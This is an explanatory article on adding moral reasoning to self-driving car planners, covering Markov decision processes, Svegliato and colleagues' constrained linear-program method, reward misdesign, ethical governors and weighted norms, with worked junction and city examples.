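# Machine ethics for self-driving cars: adding moral reasoning to an amoral navigation policy

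## How a self-driving car's planner chooses, and why it is called amoral

A self-driving car can drive without human help, even with nobody inside. *Ethical and Social Aspects of Self-Driving Cars* (Holstein, 2018) gives the example of an empty car that drives across town to pick someone up. The robotaxi company Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its busiest month in the state (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). California's Department of Motor Vehicles nonetheless barred the company's cars from the state's freeways starting November 11, citing their repeated entry into active construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

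Machine ethics is the branch of artificial intelligence research that deals with the moral behavior of machines. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes its main question as how engineers can build autonomous systems that uphold the ethical values of the society around them. The question rarely arose for older automated machines because they either worked in a closed-off space, as industrial robots do, or could not damage their surroundings. A self-driving car travels on public roads and can damage what is around it.

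Holstein argues that the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which someone must choose which people a runaway vehicle kills, is a poor model of the engineer's job. Popular debate about self-driving cars usually starts from this dilemma, but it is designed to have no good answer, while an engineering problem always has better and worse ones. How fast to pass a school and how much room to leave a cyclist are ordinary engineering questions, and they come up on every trip.

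### From sensors to steering

The software in a self-driving car runs in a loop. Perception software first combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances) with a map to describe the scene, such as a cyclist ahead on the right, a parked van and a crossing beyond it. Prediction software then estimates where each moving thing will be over the next few seconds, often as several possible paths with a probability for each. The planner uses those estimates to decide where and how fast the car drives, and control software turns the plan into steering, throttle and braking. The sensors then take new readings, and the loop starts again within a fraction of a second. Some developers train one neural network to do several of these jobs together, so the code does not always separate them.

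The planner works only from an approximation of the street. Holstein describes a car in heavy weather whose navigation system shows a road ahead, while its radar detects nothing in the way and its camera detects an obstacle. Some rule has to determine which reading to trust, and the planner receives only the result. Moral limits on the planner therefore don't protect a pedestrian whom the perception software missed, or whom the prediction software wrongly predicted would stay on the pavement.

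A self-driving car plans on two scales. A route planner works minutes ahead, choosing which streets to take and what speed to hold on each. A trajectory planner covers the next few seconds. It produces a trajectory, which is a path with a position and a speed for each moment, and replaces it several times a second as other road users move. Each scale raises different moral questions. The route planner can keep the car away from a school when lessons end, but it does not control the gap between the car and a cyclist in the same lane. The trajectory planner cannot choose a different street, but it sets that gap and therefore the risk to the cyclist, which is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do.

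### The driving task as a Markov decision process

To choose well, a planner needs a model of its task. A common one is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, used in 2021 for a car that finds its way through a simulated city. An MDP has these parts:

- a set of states, the situations the car can be in;
- a set of actions;
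- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s;
- a reward function R(s, a, s′), a number for each such step;
- a probability of starting in each state.

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. The model also assumes that the planner knows its current state for certain, which is a simplification for a car whose camera and radar can give conflicting readings. A variant called the partially observable MDP allows for uncertain states but is much harder to solve.

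In a small example loosely modeled on that simulated city, a car waits at a junction on the way to an office. It can turn onto School Street, which is one mile long with a limit of 25 mph, or onto a county road, which is two miles long with a limit of 45 mph and has no pedestrians. Turning takes 5 seconds. On either road, the car can drive at the limit, 10 mph below it or 10 mph above it. School Street is crowded with pedestrians three times in ten, and the car finds out only after it has turned. The states are therefore the junction, School Street when quiet, School Street when crowded, the county road and the office. The reward for each action is minus the number of seconds it takes, so the planner scores highest when the car arrives soonest.

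A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state, such as "turn onto School Street, then drive at 35 mph if it is quiet or 15 mph if it is crowded." The value of a state under a policy is the total reward the car can expect from that state onward, with later rewards reduced by a discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps away by γ², and so on. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight when γ = 0.99 but almost none when γ = 0.9, which makes the planner short-sighted.

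The best policy is the one with the highest value in every state. Its values satisfy the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V\*(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V\*(s′) ], with the sum running over all next states s′

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best available action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. In the example, one can find these values by working backward from the office, which has value 0 because the trip ends there. One mile at 35 mph takes 103 seconds, so the value of School Street is −103 at best. At the junction, with γ = 0.99, the value of turning onto School Street is −5 + 0.99 × (0.7 × −103 + 0.3 × −103), or about −107. The same calculation gives the following values for other policies, ignoring the seconds spent accelerating.

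| Policy | Drive if School Street is quiet | Drive if School Street is crowded | Value at the junction |
|---|---|---|---|
| School Street, always 35 mph | 103 s | 103 s | −107 |
| County road, always 55 mph | 131 s | 131 s | −135 |
| School Street, 35 mph if quiet, 15 mph if crowded | 103 s | 240 s | −148 |

The planner takes School Street at 35 mph, ten over the limit, through the crowd as well as without it.

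A trajectory planner works on the same principle, but its states are positions and speeds, and its actions are small changes in steering and acceleration. Many such planners generate a batch of candidate trajectories, score each one and keep the best, instead of using a full MDP.

### What "amoral" means

The winning policy in the table is an example of what Svegliato and colleagues call the optimal amoral policy. It is the best policy for the driving task alone, and the problem the planner solved contained no moral requirement. In their simulations, the standard car, which had no ethical framework, drove the shortest route at high speed.

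In the example, the car's model already includes the crowd as a separate state with its own probability. The crowd doesn't affect the car's choice because the reward depends only on travel time, and a mile at 35 mph takes 103 seconds however many children are on the pavement. Better sensors would therefore not solve the problem. Svegliato and colleagues built their car in the same way. Each road state records whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy, but the reward depends only on how long each action takes.

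An amoral policy is not necessarily immoral. If School Street were three miles long, the planner would choose the county road and keep the car away from the school, for reasons unrelated to the pupils. Under Svegliato and colleagues' definitions, the optimal amoral policy may be either moral or immoral. However, a detour for roadworks or a change in traffic can switch it from one to the other, and nothing in the objective would reflect the difference.

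An amoral planner still reflects value judgments, because somebody has to choose how much each outcome counts in its reward function. In the example, the planner loses one point for each second of the passenger's time and none for frightening a child. Trajectory planners usually score several things at once, such as progress, smoothness and distance from other road users. If a second of delay loses 1 point and a hard brake loses 20, the designer has decided that sparing the passenger one jolt is worth twenty seconds, and the planner may steer around a pedestrian where different weights would have made it stop. Holstein finds the same kind of trade-off earlier, when the manufacturer buys parts. Lidar gives good data in most weather but is expensive, while cameras and ultrasonic sensors are cheaper and do worse in rain. A manufacturer that saves money on sensors accepts a higher chance of a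 wrong decision later, which Holstein says could be ethically unacceptable if it leads to deaths. Calling a planner "amoral" therefore means only that nobody wrote an explicit moral requirement into its objective, though its design may still involve moral choices.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Engineers keep real self-driving cars from driving into crowds by capping their speed, adding emergency braking and heavily penalizing paths that come too close to an obstacle. Whether these measures make a car ethical depends on which kind of ethical agent is meant. The philosopher James Moor set out several kinds in *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006) and went through them again for general readers in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009).

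An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, typically for safety or security. Moor's examples are devices that warn pilots when a plane is near the ground or on a collision path, and cash machines that check the balance and hand out the right amount. He describes such machines as having "designed reflexes". An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor describes implicit agents as acting according to ethics and explicit agents as acting from ethics. He also defines a weaker kind, the ethical impact agent, which is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. The strongest kind, the full ethical agent, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as a normal adult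 human does.

A car with an amoral planner and a good emergency brake is an implicit ethical agent. It behaves well in the situations its engineers foresaw. Svegliato and colleagues argue that careful construction alone may fail to produce ethical behavior, so many autonomous systems must be explicit agents. Moor also thought that to aim only for implicit agents was "to be content with too little". The objection to explicit agents he took most seriously was that ethics depends heavily on common sense, and the computers of 2009 had little of it outside well-defined domains. He answered that a machine might still do well enough in a limited set of situations. Driving partly fits that description, because roads have lanes, signs and written rules, but they also have construction crews and police officers waving traffic through.

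A planner can represent ethics more or less explicitly. A route planner that checks its policy against a list of forbidden states represents a moral consideration in a form that an outsider can read and dispute. However, it does not weigh one principle against another, which Moor's definition also requires. Its practical advantage over a purely implicit design is that a designer can find the moral requirement in one place and change it without changing the rest of the planner.

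### Where moral content can enter

Designers who want more than an amoral planner have four main places to work:

- In the reward, they can subtract points for conduct such as speeding past a crowd, which puts harm and travel time into a single sum.
- With a constraint, they leave the reward alone and exclude every policy that fails a moral test, accepting whatever loss of time follows (the price of morality).
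- With a filter on single actions, which the robotics literature calls an ethical governor, they have a separate program label each action as required, permitted or prohibited just before the car performs it.
- Through training data or human feedback, they let the system learn from cases that people have already judged, or from rewards for picking the more moral of two actions.

Where a moral rule is applied affects how the car drives, even when the rule is the same. In the junction example, the rule is "no more than 15 mph through a crowd". Svegliato and colleagues call an ethical governor myopic because it considers only the immediate action. Turning onto School Street breaks no rule, so the governor permits it, and the planner, which still calculates the trip's expected value as −107, makes the turn. Three times in ten the street is crowded and the governor holds the car to 15 mph, which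 lowers the trip's true expected value to −148. A planner that included the rule when comparing whole policies would have taken the county road, at −135.

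## Adding a moral constraint to a route planner

In the junction example, the car does best when its planner takes the 15 mph rule into account before choosing a road. In 2020, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein published a two-page design for such a planner, *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems*. In 2021 they extended it and tested it in their simulated city. They were reacting to what they saw as the usual method, building a planner for the task and then making "ad hoc" adjustments until it behaves acceptably. Their design keeps the task and the ethics in separate parts, so a developer can change one without changing the other.

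### The three parts of the system

An ethically compliant autonomous system, as Svegliato and colleagues define it, consists of ⟨D, E, ρ⟩:

- D, the decision-making model, holds the information needed to do the task. For the car it is an MDP built on a map of the city.
- E, the ethical context, holds the information needed to judge a policy morally, such as a list of forbidden states.
- ρ, the moral principle, is a function that takes a policy and returns "moral" or "immoral", using the ethical context.

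The planner then solves one problem:

maximize V^π over all policies π, subject to ρ(π)

The solution is the moral policy, which is the policy that performs the task best among those that pass the test. Because ρ applies to a whole policy, a designer can write rules that nobody could check one action at a time, such as "break the speed limit no more than once per trip on average".

In the 2020 version, an engineer chooses the task model and an ethicist chooses the ethical context. Morality.js, the open-source library that accompanies the work, separates the two in the same way. A developer creates an agent for the task and an ethics object, which might list three forbidden squares on a grid, then passes both to a function that solves for the policy. To try a different ethical theory, the developer replaces only the ethics object.

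The price of morality, ψ, is the largest gap in any state between the value of the moral policy and the value of the amoral one:

ψ = maxₛ | V^moral(s) − V^amoral(s) |

In the junction example, the moral policy is worth −135 at the junction and the amoral one −107, a loss of 28. But ψ is 137, because it measures the largest loss in any state, and a car already on crowded School Street needs 240 seconds at 15 mph instead of 103 at 35 mph. A car that starts at the junction and follows the moral policy never reaches that state, so a designer who wants to know the loss on an ordinary trip should look at the value of the starting state instead. In the 2020 paper's demonstration, a robot crossed a library while staying quiet and keeping its distance from people, with a ψ of 12.7, or 15.2 percent.

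If no policy passes the test, the system is unrealizable. Suppose that roadworks close the county road and that the rule bars the car from School Street whenever there is a crowd. The car can detect the crowd only after it has turned, so every policy breaks the rule three times in ten. Svegliato and colleagues advise developers in such cases to reconsider the moral implications of the system, and then perhaps to extend the task model or, if it is safe, adjust the ethical context. A developer could extend the model with an action for waiting at the junction, but this would make the system realizable only because a car that stays at the junction breaks no rule. Svegliato and colleagues also suggest settling conflicts between stakeholders by requiring a policy to satisfy several moral principles at once, although each added principle makes it less likely that any policy will pass.

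### The linear program

The Bellman equation finds the best action for each state separately. A rule about a whole trip can't be applied one state at a time, because whether the car may speed on one street can depend on how often it speeds on the others. Svegliato and colleagues therefore solve the MDP with a linear program, another standard method, in which the unknowns together describe the whole policy.

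These unknowns are called occupancy measures. μ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the car takes action a in state s, with later occasions discounted by γ. The program is:

maximize Σₛ Σₐ μ(s, a) Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) R(s, a, s′)

subject to

- Σₐ μ(s′, a) = d(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ T(s, a, s′) μ(s, a), for every state s′
- μ(s, a) ≥ 0, for every state s and action a
- c_ρ(μ)

The top line adds up the reward for each action, multiplied by how often the car takes it. (Svegliato and colleagues leave the factor T in this line implicit.) The first condition keeps the counts consistent by allowing the car to be in a state only as often as it starts there, with probability d(s′), or arrives from somewhere else. The second rules out negative counts. These lines alone would produce the amoral policy. The last line, c_ρ(μ), expresses the moral principle as a condition on the counts.

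The planner turns the answer back into a policy by dividing each μ(s, a) by the total for state s. If the car would be on a quiet street 0.8 times per trip on average and speed there 0.2 times, the policy is to speed there with probability 0.2/0.8, or one quarter.

In the junction example, with γ = 0.99, a car that turns onto School Street has a count of 0.99 × 0.7 = 0.693 for the quiet street and 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297 for the crowded one. Driving at 35 mph on both gives −5 − 0.693 × 103 − 0.297 × 103, or −107, as before. The 15 mph rule adds two equations, μ(crowded, 25 mph) = 0 and μ(crowded, 35 mph) = 0. Every visit to the crowded street then takes 240 seconds, so the solver routes the car onto the county road instead.

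For a flat ban like this one, an engineer could get the same result by deleting the two actions from the model and solving it the ordinary way. Occupancy measures are needed when the rule sets a budget, such as one violation per trip, because the solver then has to add up violations over all states. Since the counts are discounted, a violation late in a trip uses slightly less of the budget than an early one.

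Svegliato and colleagues sketch a proof that any moral principle can be written as a condition on μ. If the condition is linear, as in all three ethical contexts they tried, standard methods such as the simplex algorithm can solve the program. They expect that theories such as utilitarianism and Kantianism may need nonlinear conditions, which they leave to future work.

### The simulated city

The simulated city has roads between named locations, including a school, a college, a train station and an office. The speed limit is 25 mph on city streets, 45 mph on county roads and 75 mph on highways. At each location the car takes 5 seconds to turn onto a road, and only then observes whether pedestrian traffic is heavy (probability 0.2) or light. It then accelerates to 10 mph under the limit, to the limit or to 10 mph over it, taking 2 seconds for each 10 mph, and cruises to the next location.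 It can also wait at a location for 120 seconds at a time. The reward depends only on how long these actions take.

On one mile of city street, the amoral car drives at 35 mph and takes 102.9 seconds. Under a rule against speeding, it drives at 25 mph and takes 144 seconds, which is 41.1 seconds, or 40 percent, longer. When the turn and the acceleration are included, the times are about 115 and 154 seconds, an increase of 34 percent. The same rule adds less time per mile on faster roads, where 10 mph is a smaller share of the limit.

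| Road | One mile at 10 mph over the limit | One mile at the limit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| City street (25 mph) | 102.9 s | 144.0 s | 41.1 s (40%) |
| County road (45 mph) | 65.5 s | 80.0 s | 14.5 s (22%) |
| Highway (75 mph) | 42.4 s | 48.0 s | 5.6 s (13%) |

A rule about speed can also change the car's route. For the amoral car, a mile of city street takes as long as 2.4 miles of highway. Under the rule, it takes as long as 3 miles, so the car will take longer highway detours to avoid city streets. A ban on speeding made three trips across the city take about 15 to 20 percent longer for Svegliato and colleagues' car, which is plausible for a mixture of road types.

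### The case against editing the reward

A designer could try to get the same behavior by penalizing bad conduct in the reward function. Svegliato and colleagues object that the effects are unpredictable, because a small change to the reward can produce a large change in behavior. They also object that travel time and moral wrongs are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common unit. Adding them together sets an exchange rate between them that is hidden in the model.

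Both problems appear in the junction example if the designer subtracts p points whenever the car exceeds 15 mph on crowded School Street. If p is 93 or less, the car still speeds through the crowd. At 94, it switches to the county road. A designer who tested only trips from the junction might settle on p = 100 and miss that a car starting its trip on School Street would still speed, because it would lose 137 points by slowing down and only 100 by speeding. The penalty has to exceed 137 to prevent that, and it would have to be twice as large if the street were two miles long.

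Published driving rewards contain worse errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on cars trained by reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards. They examined ten closely and could calculate total scores for nine. In seven of those, a drive that ended in a crash halfway to the destination scored higher than staying parked. They also calculated how often a car could crash before each reward favored staying parked. All nine rewards, including one from a racing game, tolerated crashes at least as often as the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 or 17. All eight teams that described their methods had tuned the reward by trial and error. Knox and colleagues warn that a reward tuned this way may suit the situations in which the team tested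 it and have unknown effects elsewhere.

This evidence supports Svegliato and colleagues' claim that rewards are hard to get right, but Knox and colleagues want designers to keep using rewards and write better ones. They think designers can legitimately trade one real goal of driving against another if the weights are correct, and they explore using money as the common unit. If harm and time can share a scale, a strict constraint gives up too much, because it requires any delay needed to avoid even the smallest violation. For example, a flat rule against speeding would hold a car carrying someone having a heart attack to 25 mph on an empty street.

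With a constraint, too, somebody has to decide how many pedestrians count as heavy traffic and how fast is too fast among them, and small changes to these numbers can have large effects. In the junction example, raising the limit for crowds from 18 to 19 mph moves the car from the county road back to School Street. So a constraint does not make the car's route any easier to predict, but it does guarantee that the car obeys whatever limit is set, as long as the model is right. A penalty guarantees this only while it is larger than what the planner would gain by breaking the limit. However, a constraint may leave the planner with no policy at all, which a penalty never does.

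Some rules have no equivalent penalty. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) give the example of a robot that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much time as possible in another. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves open to it at each step. No fixed number of points for each place will reliably produce that policy. Either the robot neglects one of the two required places, or all three places earn the same and it has no reason to prefer one policy over another. The usual algorithms for learning under constraints are still closely related to penalties, because they add up weighted rewards and adjust the weights as they go. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' guarantee for their own method also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint by a margin.

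### The user study

Svegliato and colleagues compared the two methods in a study of seven planning and robotics experts who had worked with MDPs but had no experience in ethics. Each expert received the finished task model for driving to the office from anywhere in the city and used both methods, in random order, to make the car obey the same moral requirements. One method was to edit the reward function, and the other was to fill in an ethical context of duties, penalties and a tolerance. The requirements prohibited the car from ever driving over the speed limit in heavy pedestrian traffic. It could drive over the limit in light traffic, or at the limit in heavy traffic, at most once per trip on average.

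Every policy from an ethical context was the fastest one allowed and had exactly one violation. Most policies from an edited reward failed. Some were faster but had more than one violation, while others had fewer than one but were slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with the ethical context and 45 minutes with the reward.

The constrained car had exactly one violation because violations save time, so the best permitted policy uses up the whole allowance. A penalty is a poor tool for hitting such a target, as a trip over three one-mile city streets shows. In heavy traffic, driving at 25 mph instead of 15 saves 96 seconds per street. In light traffic, driving at 35 mph instead of 25 saves 41 seconds. If the designer bans speeding in heavy traffic outright and charges the same penalty for every other violation, there are three possible outcomes:

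- With a penalty below 41 points, the car commits a violation on every street, or three per trip.
- With a penalty between 41 and 96, it does so only in heavy traffic, or 0.6 times per trip.
- With a penalty above 96, it never does.

No penalty value gives an average of one violation, except at an exact tie, where nothing makes the planner choose the right mixture. The linear program reaches this average by committing the violations in heavy traffic, which save the most time, and speeding on one of the streets half the time that its traffic is light.

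This also means that the requirement suited the constraint method. The tolerance in a duty-based ethical context measures "at most once in expectation," so the experts could enter the rule almost as written. A flat ban would probably have produced a smaller gap, since any large enough penalty enforces a ban. The sample was also small, at seven people, and the method's inventors ran the study.

Other research also finds that people have trouble writing rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) cites earlier evidence that experienced practitioners struggle even in Hungry-Thirsty, a small test world about finding food and water. A stricter comparison would let people revise their rewards. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), 14 robotics experts wrote driving rewards over four rounds, and the researchers judged the results by seven kinds of violation, including collisions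 and leaving the track.

### Filters that judge one action at a time

The roboticist Ronald Arkin devised the ethical governor for armed military robots and named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the engine within safe bounds. The software sits between the robot's controller and its actuators. When the controller proposes to fire, the governor checks first that no prohibition forbids it, then that the rules of engagement require it. If the proposal fails either check, the governor blocks it and notifies the planning software, which can look for another plan. In the junction example, that notice would come too late, because the car would already have turned onto School Street.

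A filter can simulate the results of an action several seconds ahead. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes a small wheeled robot that simulated about 30 possible next actions every half second. Each simulation covered the next 10 seconds and included both the robot and anyone near it. A second robot played a person heading for a hole, and the first robot left its route and headed it off in every run. With two such "people" in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 percent of 33 runs and both in 9 percent. When the two dangers scored the same, the robot tried to reach both people at once and could end up reaching neither. Winfield and colleagues attribute the rescues to small random differences in starting position and timing, which led the robot to detect one danger before the other. A planner that compared whole sequences of actions could have picked one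 person to save first and kept to that plan.

A filter is still useful, and a car could combine one with a moral policy. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, argue that a separate ethical layer works as a fail-safe just before the robot acts, and that people can inspect and formally verify it without examining the rest of the controller. A moral policy, by contrast, depends on the model behind it. If the map leaves out a school, the linear program cannot take it into account when choosing a route, but a filter that uses live sensor readings could still slow the car near children.

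Svegliato and colleagues acknowledge that their system is only as good as its task model, ethical framework and ethical context. They recommend that developers document the gaps. For example, if a car's ethical context covers pedestrians but not wildlife, developers should say so in the user manual.

### Norms with weights

Svegliato and colleagues knew of only one other system that applied explicit moral rules to whole sequences of actions, which Kasenberg and Scheutz described in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017). It expresses norms in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements that use terms such as "always" and "until", and gives each norm a weight. Their simulated cleaning robot has four norms: keep the rooms clean (weight 1), don't interrupt people who are talking (5), don't get damaged (200) and don't let humans be injured (40,000). The robot may suspend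 a norm at any step, but each suspension adds the norm's weight to a total penalty, and the robot plans its actions to keep that total as low as possible.

When the robot finds a puddle that would damage it, it waits three steps for the water to evaporate, at a cost of 2.97, because vacuuming would cost 200. When it finds broken glass, it vacuums it up and accepts the damage. A person has a one in eight chance of walking in at each step, so leaving the glass for even one step costs at least 5,001. In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who may be on the phone. It interrupts the call and leaves the glass on the floor permanently, at a cost of about 104.

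The permanently dirty room accounts for 100 of that 104 because the discount factor is 0.99. With a factor of 0.995, the dirty room would contribute 200, and the robot would vacuum up the glass and damage itself instead. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that whether future wrongs should count for less is debatable.

Svegliato and colleagues object that this approach cannot guarantee ethical behavior, because it represents both the task and the ethics with weights. That is true of the cleaning robot, whose task is itself a norm with a weight of 1. But the method can also put norms strictly ahead of other goals. It first narrows the robot's options to the actions with the lowest violation cost, and a separate program can then pursue a goal using only those actions. Used this way, the method works much like a constraint, but when norms conflict it can still minimize the violation cost, whereas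 Svegliato and colleagues' system could be unrealizable.

The main drawback of Kasenberg and Scheutz's method is that the time and memory it needs grow exponentially with the number of norms, so it soon becomes impractical. In Svegliato and colleagues' duty-based version, the computation needed to check a policy grows only linearly with the number of duties, but each duty applies to a single state and cannot express a rule containing "until".

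## Three ethical contexts for the same car

The linear program can enforce any moral rule that a designer manages to write as a condition on how often the car takes each action. Svegliato and colleagues wrote three kinds of rule for the car in their simulated city and modeled each on a theory from moral philosophy:

- Under divine command theory, an act is right or wrong because a god commands or forbids it. The car's version is a list of forbidden states.
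- Under W. D. Ross's theory of prima facie duties, several duties bear on an act and can pull in different directions. The car's version is a set of penalties with a limit on their total.
- Under virtue ethics, a right act is one that a virtuous person would do. The car's version is a collection of example drives to copy.

The city, the task and the reward are the same in all three ethical contexts, so any difference in driving comes from the context. The car's three speeds are low (10 mph under the limit), normal (at the limit) and high (10 mph over).

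### Forbidden states

This context is a single set, ⟨F⟩, of forbidden states. A policy π is moral if

T(s, π(s), f) = 0 for every state s and every f in F

In other words, the policy never chooses an action that has any chance of leading to a forbidden state.

The car's list forbids hazardous states, which are all road states at high speed, and inconsiderate states, which are those at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic. The car chooses its speed after seeing the traffic, so it can always obey by slowing down. If the list forbade heavy traffic at any speed, the car would have to stay parked forever.

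The test is strict because it requires a probability of exactly zero. If the car's speed control had a one-in-a-million chance of overshooting the limit by 10 mph, the test would rule out even driving at the limit.

With both parts of the list in force, the fastest the car may drive is normal speed in light traffic and low speed in heavy traffic. One mile of city street takes 144 seconds in light traffic (80 percent of the time) and 240 seconds in heavy traffic (20 percent), for an average of 163.2 seconds. The amoral car averages 102.9 seconds, so the rules make the trip 60.3 seconds, or 59 percent, longer. The ban on high speed adds 41.1 seconds, and slowing down for crowds adds the other 19.2. The same rules add 29 percent to the travel time on a county road and 17 percent on a highway.

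### Duties with penalties and a tolerance

*The Right and the Good* (Ross, 1930) defines a prima facie duty as a consideration that would settle what to do if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. Someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose has a prima facie duty to turn up, but may break the promise to help the victims of an accident.

The car's version is ⟨Δ, φ, τ⟩, where Δ is a set of duties, φ(δ, s) is the penalty for neglecting duty δ in state s, and τ is the tolerance. A policy is moral if

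Σₛ d(s) J^π(s) ≤ τ

where J^π(s) is the total penalty the car can expect from state s onward:

J^π(s) = Σₛ′ T(s, π(s), s′) [ Σ φ(δ, s′) + J^π(s′) ]

The inner sum covers the duties the car neglects in state s′. This definition adds up penalties without discounting them, so it is slightly stricter than the linear program.

The car has two duties, smooth operation and careful operation. It neglects smooth operation when it drives at low speed in light traffic, which holds up other people for no reason, and the penalty is low. It neglects careful operation when it drives at high speed, or at normal speed in heavy traffic, and the penalty is high. Both penalties also vary with pedestrian traffic.

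As in the user study, the planner uses its tolerance where that saves the most time, but now some violations use up more of it than others. Suppose, for example, that the tolerance is 3 and the penalties are 5 for high speed in light traffic, 10 for normal speed in heavy traffic and 20 for high speed in heavy traffic. On the one-mile street, normal speed in heavy traffic uses 0.2 × 10 = 2 units on average and saves 19.2 seconds, or 9.6 seconds per unit. High speed in light traffic uses 0.8 × 5 = 4 units and saves 32.9 seconds, or 8.2 per unit. The planner therefore uses 2 units to drive at normal speed whenever traffic is heavy. It uses the last unit to drive at high speed on a quarter of the occasions when traffic is light, and the average time falls from 163.2 to 135.8 seconds.

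Svegliato and colleagues' car drove in much the same way with a tolerance of 9. It neglected its duties only on the first road of the trip, where it drove at normal speed in heavy traffic and chose at random between normal and high speed in light traffic.

As a side effect, the model ignores how far the car speeds. It treats a road at a given speed as a single state, so speeding for ten miles counts as neglecting careful operation once, just as speeding for one mile does. A designer could correct this by setting larger penalties for longer roads.

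### Exemplary trajectories

The last context is ⟨M⟩, a set of moral trajectories. Each is a record of a whole drive by a moral exemplar, listing every state and the action the exemplar took there. (These are much longer than the few seconds that a trajectory planner covers.) A policy is moral if α(s, π(s)) is true for every state s, where

α(s, a) is true if some trajectory in M contains state s followed by action a

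The linear program sets the count of every unmatched action to zero.

In the cautious trajectories, the car drives at normal speed in light traffic and at low speed in heavy traffic. In the proactive trajectories, it avoids highways and certain busy places, including the school and the college.

### What each context costs

The table gives the price of morality on three trips across the city, as a percentage of the amoral policy's value.

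| Ethical context | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Forbidden states | Hazardous | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden states | Hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Exemplars | Cautious | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
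| Exemplars | Cautious and proactive | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

The full list of forbidden states and the cautious exemplars give identical figures on every task. The reason is visible when the three contexts are set against the six combinations of speed and traffic:

| Pedestrian traffic | Low speed | Normal speed | High speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Neglects smooth operation | Passes every test | Hazardous; neglects careful operation |
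| Heavy | Passes every test | Inconsiderate; neglects careful operation | Hazardous; neglects careful operation |

The cautious exemplars use only the two combinations that pass every test. The forbidden list also allows low speed in light traffic, but a planner that minimizes travel time never chooses it. The two contexts therefore produce the same driving behavior despite their different rules. If the reward also counted fuel, the car might drive slowly in light traffic where the rules allow it, and the results for the two contexts could differ.

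A tolerance of zero would produce the same driving, since it allows neither duty to be neglected. Raising the tolerance from zero to three reduces the performance loss on task 1 by 5.06 percentage points. Going from three to six reduces it by another 4.11, and from six to nine by another 4.05. The reductions get smaller because the planner uses its best opportunities first.

The car's strictness depends more on these settings than on the ethical theory behind them. With a tolerance of 3, the duties reduce task performance more than a ban on hazardous states alone does, but with a tolerance of 6 they reduce it less on tasks 1 and 2.

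The proactive exemplars raise the cost most, nearly doubling it for task 2. On one trip from home to the office, the amoral car took three roads, the last a highway. The car that followed both kinds of exemplar took five smaller roads past a pizza place, a grocery store and the town hall.

These last figures do not fit the published definition. An action passes if any trajectory in M contains it, so adding trajectories can only permit more actions, and the price of morality should stay the same or fall. Svegliato and colleagues report that it rises. The figures make sense if the proactive examples worked as a ban, requiring the car to drive cautiously and also keep off highways. It is hard to express a ban with a positive example, because a drive that avoids the school shows that another route is acceptable but not that the school route is wrong.

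Some evidence from outside the simulation also suggests that moral theories agree about driving. In a study described by NC State (2025), philosophers who were utilitarians, deontologists (who judge acts by rules) and virtue ethicists all reached the same conclusions about moral decisions in traffic. The identical rows in the table are much weaker evidence of agreement, because the same three researchers wrote both contexts and put the same idea of good driving into each.

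### How well the encodings match the theories

Rosalind Hursthouse's *Virtue Theory and Abortion* (1991) sets out rule-based ethics in two premises. The first is that an action is right if it accords with a moral rule, and the second specifies what makes something a moral rule, such as that God laid it on us or that reason requires it. A list of forbidden states supplies the first premise but omits the second, which is what would make the theory one of divine command. A traffic code or a parents' committee could produce the same list. For example, the npm listing for *Morality.js* creates a "DivineCommandTheory" from the numbers 0, 4 and 10. The encoding can also represent only what a god forbids, not a command to do something.

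The duties context is closer to its source. Ross thought there are several basic duties, none of them absolute. His list, which he did not claim was complete, includes keeping promises, repairing wrongs, returning favors, justice, helping others, improving oneself and not injuring others. He thought the duty not to injure is more binding than the duty to help, and the car's larger penalty for careless driving reflects a similar ranking.

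However, duties in Ross's theory give way to other duties, whereas the car's give way to a shorter travel time. The two duties in the simulation never conflict, because at each level of traffic one speed satisfies both. When the car drives at normal speed through a crowd, it neglects careful operation without fulfilling any other duty. Svegliato and colleagues put travel time in the reward, where it is not weighed against the duties, although one could argue that the passenger's time also matters morally because the car has implicitly promised a prompt trip.

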